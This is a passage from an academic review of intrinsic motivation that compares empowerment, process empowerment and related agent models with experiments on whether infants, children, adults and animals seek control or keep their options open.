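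An agent that maximises empowerment has no intermediate value to return to, so keeping empowerment above zero is better described as viability than homeostasis. Whether zero empowerment means an agent can't recover without outside help depends on the horizon over which empowerment is measured. A patient under anaesthetic can't influence the next few minutes but wakes when the drug wears off. The patient's empowerment would be zero over those minutes, but a longer horizon would include what the patient can do after waking.

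The main limit of Guckelsberger and Salge's argument, as they acknowledge, is that empowerment maximisation doesn't by itself give an agent a precarious existence, meaning one it must keep working to maintain. That has to come from the designer or from the agent's dependence on its environment. Their argument is conceptual, although they cite an earlier simulation in which empowerment-seeking agents survived severe energy shortages.

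### Control on a windy bridge

Disturbances are a particular problem for open-loop empowerment, which considers only plans fixed in advance. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) define a closed-loop version called process empowerment. They test it on a narrow bridge between two regions, with fatal drops on both sides. At each step, wind may push the agent to a random neighbouring square.

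When empowerment is calculated over fixed action sequences, many of the sequences for crossing the bridge end in a fall, so empowerment drops towards the middle. A greedy agent therefore stays on the near side, even though the far side offers many more options. Process empowerment includes the agent's ability to correct its position after each gust, so it rises steadily across the bridge and a greedy agent crosses. The two measures are equal when there is no wind, and the gap widens as the wind gets stronger.

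In a second test, a simple controller tries to send the agent down a hallway but ignores a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Some of the agent's moves come from the controller and others from seeking empowerment three steps ahead. Without noise, both process and open-loop empowerment guide the agent round the obstacle. When one move in five is random, only process empowerment succeeds. In the last test, the controller drives the agent round a track and sometimes steers it towards a crash. Process empowerment keeps the agent on a workable route even when a quarter of its moves are random, whereas open-loop empowerment almost always fails.

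Tiomkin and colleagues call this effect "empowerment cushioning". The agent keeps some room for error because a random push could otherwise leave it without control. Like the shivering animal, it acts before the disturbance, but it has no warning of any particular gust. These are good tests of viability under disturbance, and they also show that better regulation doesn't necessarily reduce danger. The agent with the better measure crosses the bridge because it will have more options on the other side, a risk that the agent with the poorer measure never takes.

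In all these tests, the noise affects the agent's movement. None of them disturbs an internal variable such as energy and measures how quickly it recovers.

### Does it matter where the disturbance comes from?

*The Source of Disturbance Matters* (Ziegler, 2026) compares three sources of disturbance in one simulated regulator. External disturbances are independent from one step to the next. A fraction ρ of each internal disturbance carries over to the next step. Control-generated disturbances come from the regulator's own corrections, as when a robot steers too sharply and its wheels slip. The regulator adjusts how strongly it controls an uncertainty variable, using mathematics from quantum-like models of cognition. It is not an empowerment, MOP or active inference agent.

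Within the range tested, persistent internal disturbances put the heaviest load on the regulator. This is partly because fluctuations accumulate. Their variance is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ measures the carry-over, so at ρ = 0.9 it is 5.3 times as large as with no carry-over. Ziegler therefore ran a second version that held the long-run size of the fluctuations constant. The load grew less steeply, but the regulator still did better when it strengthened its control before each disturbance than when it reacted afterwards. This supports anticipation as a general safeguard, even without a cue like the bell.

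When strengthening control itself creates disturbance, the amount is proportional to the square of the increase in control. Raising control by 0.4 in one jump therefore causes four times as much disturbance as raising it by 0.1 four times. As Ziegler increased the disturbance caused by a correction of a given size, more disturbance at first reached the regulated state. With further increases, the regulator largely stopped strengthening its control. Ziegler warns that this drop in activity is neither an improvement in performance nor proof of instability. A test of homeostasis should therefore record how much an agent acts to correct its internal state, as well as how far that state strays.

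Ziegler ran 50 simulations for each setting of the correction cost and ten for each of the other settings, all with a single invented regulator. The results are a reason to test sources of disturbance separately, but not a basis for predicting how the three kinds of agent would rank.

### The missing test

In its comparisons of all three agents, Moreno-Bote's group doesn't report suddenly changing an agent's energy and measuring its recovery, so the comparisons can't establish homeostasis for any of the agents. Belikov proposes testing intrinsic objectives in a world where limited energy makes otherwise stable habits unsustainable. That would show whether scarcity stops agents from getting stuck in one place, but an agent could pass by staying viable without keeping its energy stable.

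A suitable experiment would give all three agents a variable that is dangerous when too high or too low, such as temperature, and push it up in some trials and down in others. An agent that took no action would serve as a control, because a body may drift back to normal without regulation. In some trials, a signal would come before the push, to separate anticipation from reaction. The experiment should include two versions of the active inference agent, one with equal preferences for all survivable temperatures and one with a narrow preference for the middle, to measure how much of its recovery came from the preference.

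Moving should also use more energy than resting, which it does not in the food world. If it did, the MOP animal's varied behaviour would itself disturb its energy store, and the animal would have to stay still for longer or eat more often.

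## Do people and animals act to gain control or keep options open?

Modellers choose a simulated agent's motives, but researchers have to infer the motives of people and animals from their behaviour. Psychologists began doing this long before anyone measured control in bits. In 1959, Robert White argued that drives such as hunger and fear couldn't explain why well-fed animals explore or why children spend so long handling objects. He proposed a separate motive, effectance, which animals and people satisfy by having an effect on their surroundings. In White's view, this motive helps them build competence they will need later.

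Salge and colleagues explain in evolutionary terms how a motive to seek control could exist without an immediate benefit. Natural selection can favour a drive because it helps on average, and animals then act on it even when doing so is useless or harmful. An animal might therefore seek control for its own sake, although control became attractive only because it helped the animal's ancestors survive.

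White thought that interest fades once a situation offers no new possibilities, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment stays beside the most controllable thing it can find. A child who tires of a light switch fits White's account better than empowerment.

### Shocks that an animal can't stop

The best-known experiments on control tested what happens when animals lack it. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs. One group could end each shock by pressing a panel, while a second group received matching shocks they could not end. The researchers later put the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping a barrier. Dogs from the first group learned to jump, but most of those from the second group repeatedly failed to escape. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions made no difference, and the effect became known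 as learned helplessness.

Later work with rats led Maier and Seligman to reverse this explanation in 2016. They now hold that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that animals learn that they have control. In their account, long shocks activate a group of serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which suppresses attempts to escape. If the animal can stop the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quietens those cells. When experimenters switched off that part of the cortex, rats still learned to stop the shocks but later behaved as if they had never had control.

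The revision matters for theories of control because an animal has to detect control before it can seek it. Most of the simulated agents described earlier are given the true transition probabilities from the start, so they don't have to learn whether they have control.

These experiments match the amount of shock between the groups, so they separate the effects of control from those of the shock. The effects could still come from information, since a dog that can end a shock also knows when it will end. The experiments also show how control affects animals, not whether animals seek it when nothing harmful is happening. A human study that Salge and colleagues cite doesn't show that people seek control either. People in it associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high, but they may have been frustrated because they were failing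 at the task.

### Why control is hard to isolate

Controllable situations are often informative and rewarding too. Suppose a box has two buttons and two lights, and each button turns on a different light. Someone who doesn't know the wiring can't control which light comes on, because each button is equally likely to turn on either one. Pressing one button reveals the wiring, which provides 1 bit of information and raises the person's empowerment from zero to 1 bit. If a coin comes out whenever the left light comes on, the person can also earn coins reliably from then on.

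People who wanted information, control or money would therefore all make the same first press, and their behaviour should differ only afterwards. There is then nothing more to learn about the box, so someone who wanted information would leave. Someone who wanted money would press one button over and over, and someone who wanted control would have a reason to stay even if neither light paid anything.

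Experimenters can also use unpredictable outcomes to separate the motives. As *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) points out, empowerment is low on slippery ice, while agents that seek novelty or information often suffer from the noisy TV problem described earlier. An experimenter can therefore let people choose between varied outcomes that they control and equally varied outcomes that they don't.

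### Infants, toddlers and star machines

Experiments on infants in the 1970s used a similar contrast. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Three-month-old babies kicked to make it move. In related studies, babies worked a mobile or lights by turning their heads, and they kept doing so even when they no longer watched the result, apart from a quick glance to check that it had worked. They smiled and cooed when their actions reliably produced the effect but not when it happened independently of them, so the movement alone doesn't explain their pleasure. This is some of the best evidence that people value control itself, although smiling isn't a choice between more and less control.

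One study found that two-year-olds can learn to predict an event without trying to cause it. When the children saw a hand push a toy car into a block, after which a light came on, they pushed the car themselves to get the light. When the car moved on its own, they learned the same association and looked towards the light in expectation, but didn't try to produce it.

To separate the reliability of outcomes from their variety, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned a star into another star. In the first machine, the size of the slot determined the size of the new star. The second produced the same size whichever slot the narrator used, and the third produced sizes at random. Only the first gives control over size, because the second lacks variety and the third lacks reliability.

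The participants first had to make particular objects. Asked for an extra-small star, 81 per cent of adults and 46 per cent of children chose the correct new slot on the first machine, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They then chose a machine to keep, either for "work" making new things or for play:

| Machine | Control over size | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
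|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot determines size | 1.58 bits | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Always the same size | 0 bits | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Random size | 0 bits | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

(Some of these percentages come from working backwards from the published test statistics. The paper prints 66.7 per cent for adults who chose the random machine for work, but this must be a misprint for 6.67, because 75 per cent chose another machine.)

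The work choices show that people recognise control and use it when they have something to make, but any sensible reward-seeker would do the same. The play choices are therefore a better test of intrinsic motivation. In play, adults still preferred the controllable machine, even though they had already seen nine of its outcomes and probably had little left to learn from it. This is evidence that adults seek control, but it rests on a single hypothetical choice made just after a series of tasks in which control was useful. Children showed no preference in play. Yiu and colleagues conclude that even children prefer systems they can control, but their results support this only when the children have a goal.

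A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. One gave control over size while brightness varied at random, and the other gave control over brightness while size varied at random. When the goal was to make things bigger, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the size machine, and the results for brightness were similar. Participants could therefore ignore variation that they didn't control. But both machines offer the same 1.58 bits of empowerment, so the choice between them reflects the goal that the experimenters set rather than a preference for more control.

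### Choosing what to make next

The largest study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed records of 29,493 players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make new ones. Together they tried about 4.7 million combinations. The game has 720 elements, and only about 1.3 per cent of the possible combinations work. It gives no external reward.

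Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of elements it can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to one. This measure counts useful outcomes rather than calculating a channel capacity, but the two should rank elements in much the same way in a predictable world like this one. The players didn't know which combinations would work, so the researchers used neural networks trained on word meanings and on parts of the game to estimate what a player might expect.

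The researchers then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen. Empowerment predicted the choice with a regression coefficient of 0.38 (zero would mean no relationship), compared with 0.22 for a rival model in which players prefer elements they have seldom used. Players also tended to reuse recent elements, but empowerment still predicted their choices after the researchers accounted for this.

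Success is a more serious alternative explanation, since a combination that fails can't empower the player. To control for this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. In another analysis, which included the predicted chance of success as a competing explanation, it was 0.12. With millions of choices, even a very small effect is statistically significant. The measures differ between analyses, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent effect of empowerment seems to come from players choosing combinations they expect to work.

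The players' decisions to stop are harder to explain by success. Players were more likely to continue after making elements with many uses, but recent success by itself was associated with a greater chance of stopping.

Brändle and colleagues also ran two smaller versions of the game with the same underlying rules. In one, 97 participants saw recognisable elements, and in the other, 98 participants saw scrambled pictures with meaningless names. Empowerment predicted choices in the first version (a coefficient of 0.30) but not in the second (−0.05), where participants couldn't foresee what an element might lead to. This shows that the effect depends on knowledge, though participants in the second version may still have had the same motive and been unable to act on it.

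The study provides good evidence that a measure of control predicts people's choices. It doesn't establish that people want control, because a player who wanted to discover as many elements as possible, the obvious aim of the game, would also favour elements with many uses. Matching the combinations for success controls for the immediate reward but not for these later discoveries.

### Control and achievement in an open world

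*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 children aged eight to twelve and 24 adults who played Crafter, the survival game on which Craftax-Classic is based, for up to 20 minutes. The players had no assigned goal and saw no score. The researchers calculated three quantities from each person's play: the entropy of the states visited, information gain (based on how rarely the person had tried each action in each state) and empowerment, added up over all the states.

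In adults, entropy, empowerment and information gain all rose with the number of achievements, such as collecting wood or making a tool. In children, only entropy and empowerment did. The adult result for information gain is fragile, because Lidayan and colleagues' 2025 preprint reported no significant correlation in either group. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so the researchers suggested that variety matters more early in exploration and control later.

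These are only correlations, and how the researchers measured empowerment may have produced part of them. They treated actions a player had never tried as having unpredictable results, so a player who tried more things would tend to score higher. The game's achievements also mark meaningful changes under the player's control. Someone who plays energetically for any reason will therefore tend to score well on both measures.

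The results for the artificial agents in the same study show why we can't infer a motive from a high score. Agents rewarded for novelty achieved more empowerment than the children, although nothing rewarded them for control. Agents rewarded for varied states ended up with less entropy, by the researchers' measure, than the other trained agents. The researchers didn't train an agent to seek empowerment because that would have required too much computation, so they couldn't check whether such an agent would play more like a person.

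They also recorded what the players said to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is tiny, and successful children may simply have had more goals to talk about. Still, children in open-ended play also set themselves specific goals, which none of the three measures includes.

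### Information and control as competing predictors

Dai and Gopnik (2025), in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, included the same three quantities in one statistical model of each choice. The quantities were only weakly correlated in their tasks, so the model could estimate a separate effect for each.

In the first experiment, about 40 adults combined coloured objects in a virtual pot to discover a hidden rule. In the second, 40 adults built objects from features such as colour and shape, and tried to work out which features set off a detector. The detector was unreliable, responding 80 per cent of the time to a correct object and 20 per cent of the time to a wrong one. The table shows how much the odds of choosing an option rose for each increase of one standard deviation in its score:

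| Predictor of choice | Hidden rule | Unreliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.49 times | 1.56 times |
| Information gain | 1.12 times | 1.36 times |
| Entropy | 1.10 times | 0.87 times |

In both experiments, participants whose choices scored higher on empowerment learned more. Information gain predicted learning only in the second experiment, possibly because the first used a cruder measure of it, based on how new an action was. In the second, Dai and Gopnik calculated how much each test should reduce uncertainty about the possible rules.

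This is the clearest separation of control from information in these studies: a measure of control predicts choices that information gain doesn't explain. It doesn't separate control from reward, because the researchers told participants to find the rule and offered a bonus for good performance, and an action with clear effects helps with both. Applying this analysis to free play with no bonus would be a much stronger test of whether people seek control for its own sake.

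### Do people and animals value options as such?

These studies provide little evidence about MOP, in which varied action has value whether or not it has any effect. Lidayan and colleagues measured state-visitation entropy, which isn't the quantity MOP maximises, and the MOP experiments described earlier used simulated agents.

Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2023) asked people to balance simulated pendulums of different lengths. Those who balanced them better kept the pendulum in a narrower range of states but varied their actions more. Their varied actions may resemble MOP, but they hold the pendulum steady, whereas MOP's own pole-balancing agent swings the pole widely. Ashby's law of requisite variety offers a simpler explanation, since cancelling many different wobbles requires many different corrections. The participants were also trying to balance the pendulum because the researchers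 had asked them to. The study found that skill correlates with varied action, which doesn't show that people seek variety.

In 1980, Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden tested the value of options more directly by letting pigeons choose between a situation where pecking any of several keys could earn food and one where only a single key could. The food was the same in both, yet the birds tended to prefer having several keys. Empowerment explains this preference only if the birds count pecking different keys as different outcomes. MOP predicts it directly, because more keys mean more available actions. Pigeons might also prefer several keys in case one stops working.

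Varying the number of keys would help test MOP's explanation. If the keys were the only difference between the two situations, a bird following the softmax rule with β at zero and a discount factor close to 1 would choose three keys about three times as often as one, and six keys about six times as often as one. A bird that wanted only a spare key should care much less about the difference between three and six.
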